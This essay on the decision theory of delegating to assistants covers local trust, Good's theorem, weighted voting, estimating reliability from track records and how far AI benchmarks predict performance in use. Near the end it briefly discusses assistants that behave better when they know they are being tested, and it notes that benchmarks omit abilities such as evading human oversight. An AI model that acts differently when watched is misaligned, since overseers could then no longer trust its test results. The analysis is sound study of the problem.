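*Local Trust*, an online essay based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, uses the example of a forecaster, Alice, who always has one of four credences in rain. The principal believes the following about her.

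| Alice's credence in rain | Share of days | Principal's credence in rain on learning it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before hearing a forecast, the principal has a credence of 1/15 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/5 × 0.25 = 40% in rain. On hearing "75%", the principal moves only to 70%, so Reflection fails. But local trust holds. If the principal learns only that Alice's credence is at least 75%, it may be 100%, so the principal's credence becomes (1/15 + 7/30) / (1/15 + 1/3) = 75%, exactly the threshold. The principal's credence also meets the other thresholds. On learning that Alice's credence is at least 25%, the principal's credence is 50%.

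The principal should therefore let Alice decide whether to accept any given bet on rain. Suppose a bet gains *x* if it rains and loses *y* if it doesn't. It breaks even at a credence of *y* / (*x* + *y*), and Alice accepts it when her credence is at least that high. By local trust, a principal who learned only that she had accepted would also have a credence at least that high, and would expect the bet to at least break even. A principal who learned only that she had declined would expect no gain from taking it. Delegating is therefore at least as good as always accepting or always declining, the only choices available without a forecast. A choice among more than two options breaks down into several such bets, one for each point at which a rising credence would make Alice switch options.

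Suppose the bet gains 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't, so it breaks even when the chance of rain is 72%. The principal alone would expect 0.4 × 28 − 0.6 × 72 = −32 and decline. Alice accepts on the 40% of days when her credence is 75% or 100%. It rains on three quarters of those days, so accepted bets gain an average of 0.75 × 28 − 0.25 × 72 = 3, and delegating gains an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 a day.

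### Why local trust does not collapse into Reflection

If Alice is completely certain of her own expertise, totally trusting her about everything requires Reflection, because "everything" includes bets that depend on her own opinions. Suppose the bet above is void unless Alice's credence is exactly 75%. On days when it is, she expects to gain 3 and accepts, but the principal expects 0.7 × 28 − 0.3 × 72 = −2. The principal therefore expects to lose by delegating this bet on a third of days, and so doesn't totally trust Alice. A similar bet exists whenever a principal wouldn't adopt the credences of an assistant who is certain of its expertise.

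The payoff of this conditional bet depends on Alice's credence as well as on the weather, so the bet isn't only about whether it will rain. The principal can therefore refuse to delegate it to her while still trusting her about rain. In the discussion of *Local Trust*, one reader objected that the example seemed to contain no second subject on which the principal would not defer. The reply was that the weather and Alice's credence combine into six possible states, and that local trust about rain doesn't require the principal to defer to her about most of the events made up of those states.

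A principal can have local trust in an assistant even when some of the assistant's opinions provide no evidence. Dorst and colleagues describe four equally likely states, in two of which the answer to a question is yes. The assistant is certain of the right answer in one "yes" state and one "no" state, and has a credence of 60% in "yes" in the other two. If the principal learns that the assistant's credence is exactly 60%, their own stays at 50%. If they learn only that it is at least 60%, their own rises to two thirds, and if they learn only that it is at most 60%, their own falls to one third. The principal would let this assistant place any bet on the answer.

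As in the three-state counterexample to Trust, a principal can locally trust an assistant about every yes-or-no question and still expect to lose by delegating a decision that depends on several of them at once. Dorst and colleagues show that a principal who would delegate every decision about a question with more than two possible answers also locally trusts the assistant about that question. They conjecture that the converse is also true.

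### Consulting, delegating and deciding alone

A principal who hears Alice's forecast before choosing can do better than Alice. With the bet that gains 28 or loses 72, the principal would accept when she says "100%" and decline when she says "75%", because the bet then wins only 70% of the time and needs 72% to break even. Consulting her is worth 28 / 15 = 1.87 a day, compared with 1.2 for delegating and 0 for deciding alone.

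Reading the forecast first can also help when the forecaster is underconfident. In a second example from the discussion of *Local Trust*, the principal starts with a credence of 0.5 in rain. The forecaster says 0.6 only when rain is certain and 0.4 only when rain is impossible. On an even-money bet, this forecaster always picks the right side, so the principal gains nothing by reading the forecast first. But if the bet gains 1 when it rains and loses 2 when it doesn't, it breaks even at a probability of two thirds. The forecaster therefore always declines it, while a principal who hears "0.6" knows that it will rain and accepts.

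The table shows the expected value of each approach. It includes the anti-expert from the machine example, who always considers the wrong fault more likely.

| Assistant and bet | Decide alone | Delegate | Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, gain 28 or lose 72 on rain | 0 | 1.20 | 1.87 |
| Underconfident forecaster, even-money bet of 1 on either outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Underconfident forecaster, gain 1 or lose 2 on rain | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
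| Anti-expert, even-money bet of 1 on either fault | 0 | −1 | 1 |

When the principal trusts the assistant on the subject, consulting is at least as good as delegating, and delegating is at least as good as deciding alone. The second comparison depends on trust. Delegating to the anti-expert is worse than deciding alone, but consulting is still the best approach, because a principal who knows that the advice is always wrong can do the opposite.

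### Good's theorem on free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that someone who maximises expected value should never turn down free evidence before making a decision. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the idea to two unpublished pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

The same reasoning proves that consulting is at least as good as delegating. Let *e* be an opinion that the assistant might report, and let *C*(*O* | *e*) be the principal's expected value for option *O* after hearing it. Let *O*ₑ be the option that the assistant would choose if it held opinion *e*. Then

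- consulting is worth Σ *C*(*e*) × max *C*(*O* | *e*), where the maximum is over all the options
- delegating is worth Σ *C*(*e*) × *C*(*O*ₑ | *e*)
- deciding alone is worth max Σ *C*(*e*) × *C*(*O* | *e*), where a single option must serve for every *e*.

For each opinion, a principal who consults gets the best available option. *O*ₑ and the single option a principal would choose alone are both among the available options, so neither can be better. Consulting is therefore at least as good as delegating or choosing alone for every possible opinion, and so also on average. It is strictly better than delegating if the principal might hear an opinion that would make them expect more from another option than from the assistant's choice.

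In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare deciding alone to setting one tax regime for the whole United States. If each state instead had the regime that maximised its residents' total income, no state's total would fall, so the national total could not fall either. Each state stands for a piece of advice one might receive, and its population for the probability of receiving it.

### What the theorem assumes

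The evidence must be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that getting it uses up nothing, including money, time and other opportunities. So nobody needs to have every accountant check a tax return, or to read everything on a subject before writing about it.

The principal must also expect to update correctly on the advice and then choose the best option. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm into their brain that will make them believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner would be better off without the experiment. Ordinary mistakes can have a similar effect. Suppose a principal averages Alice's forecasts with their own 40%. Even a forecast of 100% would move this principal only to 70%, so they would never accept the bet that breaks even at 72%. They would earn nothing by consulting, while delegating would earn 1.2 a day. The ordering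 therefore ranks what a principal can achieve with advice, and people often achieve less because they combine advice badly.

Finally, the options and their payoffs must stay the same. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Waiting for advice can also remove an option, for example when a seller withdraws an offer.

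Principals don't have to be able to say exactly what they learned. Skyrms, drawing on work by Paul Graves, shows that the theorem still holds if an experience simply changes their credences, as long as they would now adopt the later credences on learning what they will be. This condition is Reflection applied to one's own future opinions. A principal who expects a persuasive adviser to mislead them doesn't meet it, and may have good reason to avoid the conversation.

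### Exceptions

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* by Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader prefers the novel for its suspense, but could first look up who the villain is. That would spoil the novel and leave the reader with the biography. The information is free, but having it changes the value of an option.

Another of his cases is about advice. A psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person would take without help, and puts $1 in that box. An observer who has seen the boxes then offers the person a note on which one has the money, and the person is 90% confident that the note is correct. Without the note, they can expect the full dollar. If they read it, they will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. The unaided choice is unusually good here because the psychologist put the money in the box the person would choose anyway.

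The theorem also fails under *evidential decision theory*, which values an act partly for what it indicates about the world, including things the act doesn't cause. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a closed box alone or take it along with a visible $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the person to take it alone, and otherwise nothing. Suppose the person may look inside first, and the predictor has allowed for this. Skyrms and Schwarz observe that a follower of evidential decision theory would refuse to look. Someone who follows the theory would take the $1,000 too after looking, whatever the box contained, so agreeing to look is a sign that the box is empty.

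Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even without predictors or spoilt novels, if people can't tell exactly what their evidence is. Their example is a clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 unmarked directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the hand's position to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the viewer is left with 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the viewer's credence that the number is even rises to two thirds. If the number is even, the viewer similarly comes to favour odd. Suppose a bet on odd and a bet on even each cost 60 cents and pay $1 if they win. Before looking, the viewer should decline both, since each is worth 50 cents, but after looking, the viewer will always buy the losing one.

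A viewer who knew that their evidence was "52, 53 or 54" could work out that the hand was at 53, so the example depends on the viewer not knowing what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow accept that this description of perception is controversial, but argue that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on rejecting it. Written advice is much less open to the problem, since someone who reads "75%" normally knows that they haven't read "25%".

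For principals who are unsure how reliable an assistant is, the most relevant exceptions involve imprecise beliefs. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to people who have a range of credences instead of a single one, under the plausible existing theories of how such people should choose. Suppose someone can bet on heads with a fair coin, gaining 1.1 or losing 1, for an expected gain of 0.05. An assistant who has seen the coin offers to reveal only whether "the coin landed heads" and "this hill contains copper" have the same truth value. The person has no idea about the copper, so their credence in it ranges from 0 to 1. After either answer, their credence in heads has that range too. If they judge bets by the worst case, they will then decline the bet, so they would pay up to 0.05 not to hear the answer.

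Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, reach a related conclusion for people who only partly know how a source's signals relate to the truth, such as an investor choosing between two consultants. For them, the value of information depends on their attitude to ambiguity (unknown probabilities) and can be negative. They cite a 2023 experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko in which most of the ambiguity-averse participants placed a negative value on information. Principals who assign a precise probability to each level of reliability and maximise expected value don't face this problem, however uncertain they are.

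### When reading the advice adds nothing

Consulting and delegating can be equally good under Good's theorem, and they are in one simple and common case. Suppose a question has two answers, which the principal considers equally likely before examining the case. The principal and the assistant each form an opinion, their errors are independent, and both kinds of error are equally bad. The principal should then accept any answer they agree on, and follow whoever is more accurate when they disagree.

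For example, suppose the principal is right 80% of the time and the assistant 90%. Only the assistant is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and only the principal is right in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The assistant is therefore right in 18 out of every 26 disagreements, so a principal who consults the assistant should side with it every time. This gives 90% accuracy, the same as delegating without reading the advice.

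Unequal costs can make consulting worthwhile again. Suppose half of all items are faulty and, as in the earlier inspection example, a missed fault costs 100 and a false alarm costs 5. It is then best to flag any item with more than about a 4.8% chance of a fault. Even after judging an item sound, the assistant puts the chance of a fault at 10%, so it would flag everything, at a cost of 2.5 per item. The principal alone would do the same. But if both judge an item sound, the chance of a fault is only 0.02 / 0.74 = 2.7%, which is below the threshold. Letting those items through reduces the cost to 1.7 per item.

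Consulting also helps if the principal knows more about some cases than others. Suppose the principal's 80% is an average of 95% on familiar cases and 65% on unfamiliar ones, in equal numbers, and that the assistant is right 90% of the time on both. A principal who uses their own judgment on familiar cases and follows the assistant on unfamiliar ones will be right 92.5% of the time.

### Weighing several opinions

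With three or more opinions, the most accurate person should sometimes lose the vote. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, look for the best way to combine the opinions of people who share the same aims but differ in ability. If their errors are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is a weighted vote. Someone who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of

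*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

the natural logarithm of their odds of being right. The logarithm appears because independent evidence multiplies odds, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. An accuracy of 0.5 has a weight of zero, and anyone below 0.5 has a negative weight, so their vote counts for the opposite answer.

A judge with an accuracy of 0.8 has a weight of 1.39, and one with an accuracy of 0.7 has a weight of 0.85. Two judges of 0.7 therefore have a combined weight of 1.69 and should outvote one of 0.8. With these three judges, the best rule is a simple majority. It is right if both of the weaker judges are right, or if one of them is and the stronger judge agrees:

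0.7² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.49 + 0.336 = 0.826.

This is better than the 0.8 that the strongest judge achieves alone. But a judge with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and should decide alone, even if two judges with accuracies of 0.7 both disagree. A majority vote among these three would reduce accuracy from 0.9 to 0.868. The strongest judge should decide alone above an accuracy of about 0.845, where that judge's odds equal the product of the other two judges' odds.

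A principal's prior belief acts like another vote. If only 10% of items are faulty, the odds against a fault are 9 to 1, the same as the odds that a judge with an accuracy of 0.9 is right. A fault report from one assistant with an accuracy of 0.8 can't outweigh that, and should raise the principal's credence in a fault only to 31%. Independent fault reports from two such assistants should raise it to 64%.

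Majority voting is often the wrong rule when abilities vary widely. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) considers panels whose members' abilities follow certain probability distributions. In these panels, leaving the decision to the best member is far more likely to be optimal than a simple majority vote, especially when the panel is large. Often a weighted vote is better than both. To use any of these rules well, the principal has to know how accurate each member is.

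### Shared errors

The weights are also right only if the judges' errors are independent. People who learned from the same textbook, or AI systems trained on similar data, may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, two judges who are each right 70% of the time always give the same answer. Together they then deserve the weight of a single judge, 0.85, so the judge who is right 80% of the time should decide alone. A majority vote would always follow the pair and be right only 70% of the time.

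Much less overlap is enough to remove the benefit of voting. If the two weaker judges' errors are independent, both are wrong in 9% of cases. If both are wrong in 13.3% of cases instead, a correlation of about 0.21 between their errors, then both are right in 53.3% and they disagree in the remaining 33.3%. As long as the stronger judge's errors remain independent of theirs, a majority is right with probability 0.533 + 0.333 × 0.8 = 0.80, no better than the strongest judge alone. When judgements depend on each other, a simple sum of log odds is no longer reliable in general, though *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* identifies the best rule for one special class of such cases.

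With only two parties, shared errors don't change whom to follow, as long as the overlap is the same whichever answer is true. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and a principal 80%. However much their errors overlap, the share of cases where only the assistant is right is 10 percentage points higher than the share where only the principal is right. But overlap makes agreement less reassuring. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 97% of the time. If the assistant errs only when the principal does too, the figure falls to 89%. A principal who takes agreement as confirmation could therefore become badly overconfident.

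### When to delegate anyway

Reading advice and thinking about it take time and effort, so consulting is better than delegating only if it improves the decision enough to make up for them. With Alice's bet, consulting gains 0.67 a day more than delegating before any costs. If obtaining the forecast and thinking it through costs the principal 1 a day, consulting is worth 0.87 a day and delegating is worth 1.2. When the principal would follow the assistant in every disagreement, as in the case of 80% against 90%, consulting gains nothing, so any time or effort it takes is a reason to delegate. Delay can matter more than effort, because the advice is worthless if the opportunity disappears while the principal is reading it.

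A principal can sometimes get the benefit of consulting without reading each piece of advice. Someone who knows that Alice is overconfident when her credence is 75% can tell her in advance to act on those days as if it were 70%. She will then decline the bet that breaks even at 72%, and delegating will be worth 1.87 a day, as much as consulting. This works whenever the principal's response would depend only on the assistant's opinion and the assistant is willing to follow the instruction.

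Reading the advice is most useful when the principal knows something relevant about the case that the assistant doesn't. A doctor may give a treatment a 70% chance of working without knowing about the patient's earlier reaction to a similar drug. The patient should tell the doctor about the reaction or take it into account before agreeing to the treatment.

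## Estimating how reliable an assistant is

The calculations so far took the principal's credences about the assistant as given. In practice, principals usually have to estimate these from a record of the assistant's past answers.

### From a track record to a credence

Suppose an assistant has answered 18 of 20 questions correctly. Its observed accuracy is 90%, but an assistant that is right 80% or 95% of the time could easily have the same record. The *Beta-Binomial model* uses the record to assign a credence to each possible level of accuracy. It assumes that each answer has the same unknown probability *p* of being right, regardless of whether the other answers are right.

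The principal starts with a *prior*, meaning the credences they hold before seeing the record. A uniform prior treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given *p*, the probability of any particular sequence of *r* right and *s* wrong answers is *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ. By Bayes' theorem, the principal's new credence in each value of *p* is proportional to the prior multiplied by this probability, which here gives a curve proportional to *p*¹⁸(1 − *p*)². Statisticians call this curve a Beta distribution. Its mean is

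(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2) = 19/22 = 0.864.

The mean is below 90% because it is the same as if the principal had counted one extra right answer and one extra wrong one. The basic rule uses this mean. With 100 at stake, a principal who is right 80% of the time should expect 72.7 from delegating and 60 from deciding alone.

The curve also shows how uncertain the estimate is. After 18 right answers out of 20, the standard deviation is 7.2 percentage points, and the principal should think there is an 18% chance that the assistant is less accurate than they are. After 180 out of 200, the mean is 89.6% and the standard deviation falls to 2.1 points.

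With a short record, the prior can determine the choice. A sceptical principal might start as if they had seen five right answers and five wrong ones. After the assistant gets 18 out of 20 right, this principal's mean estimate of its accuracy is 23/30, or 76.7%, so they should keep the decision. After 180 right out of 200, the estimate is 88.1%, and both principals should delegate.

Estimating an assistant's reliability requires someone who can tell which answers were right. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, describes why this is difficult for the public. Checking an expert's record requires an independent way of knowing the truth, and people who have one have less need of the expert. Relying on official status instead makes experts easy to find but doesn't guarantee that they are reliable. Checking is easier when the truth comes out later, because someone who can't forecast rain can still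 see whether it rained.

### Reputation systems and old records

Many systems for rating strangers online are based on the same formula. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) apply it to the amounts of positive and negative feedback about a seller. A seller with seven good reports and one bad one has an expected success rate of 8/10. They rescale this rate to run from −1 to 1, so this seller scores 0.6 and a newcomer scores 0.

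To combine feedback from several buyers, the system adds up their values of *r* and *s*. This is valid only if the reports are independent. The system can also give more weight to feedback from buyers with good reputations and to feedback on larger transactions. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by praising each other and making honest sales first.

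Sellers can also change over time, so Jøsang and Ismail multiply the weight of all earlier feedback by a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1 each time a new report arrives. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives an example with a factor of 0.5. After five successes, the expected success rate is 75%, compared with 86% without forgetting. If a failure follows, the expected rate drops to just under 50%, compared with 75% without forgetting.

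Forgetting makes the order of the answers matter. Suppose the forgetting factor is 0.9 and the assistant again has 18 right answers out of 20. Its expected accuracy is 88% if its two errors came first and 73% if they came last. A principal who is right 80% of the time should delegate only in the first case.

Forgetting prevents the principal from ever becoming very certain. With a factor of 0.9, the weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … never add up to more than 10, so even an endless record counts for no more than ten fresh answers. (ElSalamouny and colleagues give the figure as eight, but the bound they prove gives ten.) The expected accuracy of an assistant that never makes a mistake therefore never exceeds 11/12, or 91.7%, and a principal who is right 95% of the time would never delegate to it.

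ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that forgetting is a mistake if the assistant's accuracy is fixed, but may help if it changes. They quote a suggestion to set the factor at 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of cases over which behaviour stays the same, but they know of no method for estimating *m*. They prefer to model the changes directly, by treating the assistant as switching between hidden states, each with its own success rate. A principal who knows when a change happened, for example because a supplier replaced the AI model behind a service, can treat the older record as evidence about a different but related assistant.

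### Many decisions that depend on one unknown accuracy

Whether to delegate a single decision depends only on the assistant's mean accuracy, but the spread around that mean matters when a principal delegates many decisions to the same assistant. In the earlier example, the principal has a credence of 0.7 that the assistant is right 95% of the time and 0.3 that it is right 50% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, the principal should expect 815 right answers, the same as from an assistant known to be right 81.5% of the time.

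If the accuracy is known, the errors are independent and mostly average out. The variance of the number of right answers is 1,000 × 0.815 × 0.185 = 151, so the standard deviation is about 12. If the accuracy is unknown, the variance has two parts:

- the ordinary variation around each possible accuracy, which averages 1,000 × (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 108
- the variation due to not knowing which accuracy is the true one, which is 1,000² × 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.5)² = 42,525.

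The total variance is 42,633, so the standard deviation is about 206. Almost all of the variance comes from the unknown accuracy. Making more decisions doesn't help, because this part of the standard deviation grows in proportion to their number.

With 100 at stake on each of 1,000 decisions, delegating them all earns 63,000 on average, and deciding alone earns 60,000. But delegating earns about 90,000 if the assistant is excellent and about 0 if it is useless. A business that needs 40,000 to cover its costs would almost certainly survive by deciding alone, but would have a 30% chance of failing if it delegated. The extra 3,000 on average doesn't justify that risk. If the assistant were known to be right 81.5% of the time, delegating would be almost as safe as deciding alone, and would earn more on average.

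Dividing the work among several assistants reduces the risk if their accuracies are unrelated. With ten such assistants handling 100 decisions each, the standard deviation falls from 206 to 66. Ten copies of one AI system would leave it at 206, because they would all be excellent or all be useless.

### What a test is worth

A principal who could learn the assistant's type before choosing would delegate to an excellent assistant and get 90 per decision, or decide alone if the assistant were useless and get 60. On average this is worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81. Without this knowledge, the best choice is to delegate, which is worth 63. Learning the type is therefore worth 81 − 63 = 18 per decision.

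Real tests are less conclusive, but the principal can value them the same way. For each possible result, they work out what their credences would be and which choice would then be best. They average the values of those choices, weighted by the probability of each result, and subtract 63, the value they could expect without testing.

Suppose the principal tests the assistant on one question with a known answer. The assistant answers correctly with probability 0.815, which raises the credence that it is excellent to 0.665 / 0.815 = 82% and makes delegating worth 73.4. If the answer is wrong, the credence falls to 19% and delegating is worth 17, so the principal should decide alone, which is worth 60. The average value with the test is 0.815 × 73.4 + 0.185 × 60 = 70.95, so the question adds 7.95 per decision.

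| Test | Delegate if | Value per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question | it is answered correctly | 7.95 |
| 3 questions | all 3 are answered correctly | 12.8 |
| 10 questions | at least 8 are answered correctly | 16.8 |
| Learning the type for certain | the assistant is excellent | 18 |

Each extra test question adds less value than the one before. The principal pays for the test once but benefits on every later decision, so a ten-question test that costs 5,000 is worthwhile for a principal who expects to make more than about 300 decisions.

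Testing an assistant is useless if no result would change the decision to delegate. A principal who is right only 55% of the time gets 10 from deciding alone. Delegating would be worth 17 even if the assistant got a test question wrong, so this principal should delegate whatever the result of a one-question test.

### Learning by delegating

Sometimes delegating to an assistant is the only way to find out how good it is. Statisticians call such choices *bandit problems*, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose odds a gambler can learn only by playing. The value of each choice includes both its immediate reward and the information it provides for later choices.

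Suppose the principal's credence that the assistant is excellent is 0.6 instead of 0.7. Delegating is then worth 0.6 × 90 = 54, so for a single decision the principal should decide alone and get 60. But if they delegate the first decision, then keep delegating after a right answer and stop after a wrong one, each later decision is worth 65.1 on average. Compared with always deciding alone, this loses 6 on the first decision and gains an average of 5.1 on each later one, so the trial is worthwhile if at least two more decisions will follow.

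Principals who look only at the next decision can give up on a good assistant. In the earlier example, the credence that the assistant is excellent starts at 0.7. If the first answer is wrong, it falls to 0.19, and deciding alone is better for the next decision. A principal who stops delegating then gets no more evidence about the assistant, even though 5% of excellent assistants get their first case wrong. If 1,000 decisions remain, ten more trials would lose about 430, but the information from them would be worth about 4,600 over the other 990.

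A principal can estimate an assistant's reliability without these trials by deciding alone and recording what the assistant would have chosen. This works if the right answer later becomes clear whichever option the principal picks. It fails for a bank that refuses a loan, because the bank never finds out whether the customer would have repaid.

### When one mistake is ruinous

Trial and error works only if the principal can recover from errors. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that most learning algorithms with proven guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, which is unacceptable for a surgical robot.

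The measure of success is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout, which is the product of the probabilities of avoiding it at each step. An assistant with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each decision has only a 37% chance of avoiding it in all of 1,000 decisions.

A clean record is less reassuring than it seems. A principal who starts with a uniform prior over the disaster rate and sees 1,000 decisions without a disaster should put the chance of disaster on the next decision at 1/1,002. But the chance that the next 1,000 decisions will all be safe is only 1,001/2,001, or about 50%. Collecting a longer record would expose the principal to the same danger.

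Plaut and colleagues model a learning system that never observes how risky its own choices are but can ask a mentor what to do in a given case, as a medical AI system might ask a supervising doctor. They also assume that an action the mentor considers safe in one case is probably safe in similar cases. Even so, they prove that in the worst case a system that asks for help on a shrinking share of cases is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, although the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

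The proof divides the possible cases into many small regions. Knowing the right action in one region gives no information about the right action in the others. The number of regions grows faster than the number of questions the system asks, so it has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, because the regions are narrow and the mentor's choices carry over to neighbouring cases. But the number of decisions grows faster still, so the accumulated risk approaches certainty.

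The outlook is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this situation that mostly acts alone and asks for help when a case is unlike any it has asked about before. As the number of cases grows, the algorithm's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of cases in which it asks both approach zero.

This can take a very long time. If one number is enough to describe each case, the upper limit on the number of questions grows as the number of cases to the power 5/6. With ten numbers, the power is 41/42. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit for a million cases is questions on about 10% of them with one number and 72% with ten. The algorithm may need fewer, but a principal with complex cases can't count on being able to stop supervising soon.

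### Choosing the assistant with the best score

A principal who tests several assistants and picks the top scorer will tend to overestimate its accuracy. Suppose ten assistants are each right 80% of the time, and each answers 50 test questions. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, and the top score averages 88.3%. A principal who is right 85% of the time would delegate to an assistant with that score, and the decisions would then be right only 80% of the time.

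*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimate and take that estimate at face value will, on average, overestimate the option's value, even if no single estimate is biased. This is because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been raised by chance error.

The effect grows with the number of candidates. With three equally good options, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 30, it is too high by about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations and the chance of picking the best is 73%. When they are two apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These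 last figures come from a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler, whose original simulation had made the overestimate shrink too quickly.

They recommend combining each estimate with a prior before comparing the options. A uniform prior isn't enough in the example, because it still gives an assistant with 44 right answers out of 50 an expected accuracy of 86.5%. Suppose the principal knows that assistants of this type average 80% and usually differ from that average by about 4 points. This knowledge is equivalent to about 100 earlier answers, 80 of them right. The assistant's expected accuracy is then 124/150, or 82.7%, so a principal who is right 85% of the time should keep the decision.

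The adjustment can also change which assistant ranks first. With the same prior, an assistant that got 9 out of 10 answers right has an expected accuracy of 80.9%, and one that got 170 out of 200 right has an expected accuracy of 83.3%. The second assistant is the better choice, despite its lower raw score (85% compared with 90%), because its record is longer.

A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. One answer is to estimate it from the scores. If the ten assistants' scores vary by no more than the 5.7 points that chance would produce, there is little evidence that the assistants differ. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) uses a more elaborate version for sets of experiments, where each result helps estimate the others but some are adjusted more than others. A simpler safeguard is to retest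 the top-scoring assistant and ignore its first score.

### When the record doesn't match the job

The test cases may differ from the ones the principal will delegate. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of routine cases and 50% of unusual ones. If 90% of the test cases are routine, it will score about 90.5%. If only half the cases in the job are routine, its accuracy will be 72.5%. Adding more test cases in the same mix would only make the principal more confident in the wrong figure. The principal can correct the estimate by recording results separately for each kind of case, as long as they know how common each kind will be in the job.

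An assistant's reliability can be hard to know in advance. Herrmann and colleagues note that delegating can change which decisions arise. An automated negotiator, for example, might enter high-stakes negotiations that its principal would never have faced. The principal's past cases are then a poor guide to what the assistant will have to handle.

An assistant's errors can also be concentrated in the decisions with the highest stakes. Suppose that 95 of every 100 decisions have a stake of 10 and the other five have a stake of 1,000. An assistant that is right 90% of the time on both kinds gains 4,760 per 100 decisions on average. An assistant that gets all five high-stakes decisions and five of the others wrong is also right 90% of the time, but it loses 4,150. A principal who is right 80% of the time on both kinds would gain 3,570 on average by deciding alone. Weighting the assistant's record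 by stake would reveal the difference. However, high-stakes decisions are often rare, and even after five right answers out of five, the expected accuracy is only 86%, starting from a uniform prior.

Some assistants behave differently when they know they are being tested. For example, an inspector may take more care with a supervisor in the room. No number of successful tests can rule this out. Suppose a principal has a credence of 60% that an assistant is always right 95% of the time, 10% that it is right 95% of the time when tested but only half the time otherwise, and 30% that it is always right half the time. A long run of excellent test results eliminates the third possibility but can't separate the first two, because both kinds of assistant would produce the same results. The credence that the assistant is good only when tested therefore rises from 10% to 14%, and its expected accuracy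 in use levels off at 88.6% however long the test continues. Only evidence gathered when the assistant can't tell a test from ordinary work would help.

### Whether AI test results predict performance in use

Principals considering an AI system often start with its score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of questions or tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that such a score supports conclusions about new cases drawn at random from the same source, and that any wider claim needs its own justification. Even the narrow conclusion fails if the system has already seen the questions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that this is increasingly difficult to prevent because developers now train on such large collections of data. A system that is normally right 80% of the time will score 86% if it has memorised 30% of the answers.

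A score's *predictive validity* is how well it predicts performance in use. A 2025 competition among 149 teams, involving AI agents for maintaining industrial equipment, provides some evidence on a closely related question. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) compares the teams' ranks on a public leaderboard with their ranks on hidden tests. It uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

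*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.69 between public and hidden scores on planning tasks across 20 teams. The public scores were therefore a useful guide to which agents were better, although individual teams moved by up to six places. However, the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden tests, a drop that would turn an apparent 88% into less than 77%.

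For tasks in which the agents had to carry out the work, the correlation was −0.13. In their retrospective analysis, Patel and colleagues describe the public scores for these tasks as essentially uninformative, but they treat the result as only suggestive because it covers just 13 teams and has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.64 to 0.45. They also cite correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between the same agents' rankings on six different benchmarks.

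Evidence from actual use is scarcer than evidence from tests, including hidden ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses. A high score therefore doesn't rule out harmful errors, but a principal would also need to know how often the models made them and how often doctors make similar ones. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports the same pattern in education, healthcare and software engineering, and adds that people's short-term results with AI help can be mistaken for a lasting improvement in their abilities.

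Benchmarks can also leave out the errors that would harm a principal most. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found no questions on several abilities that could lead to a loss of control over AI systems, including evading human oversight.

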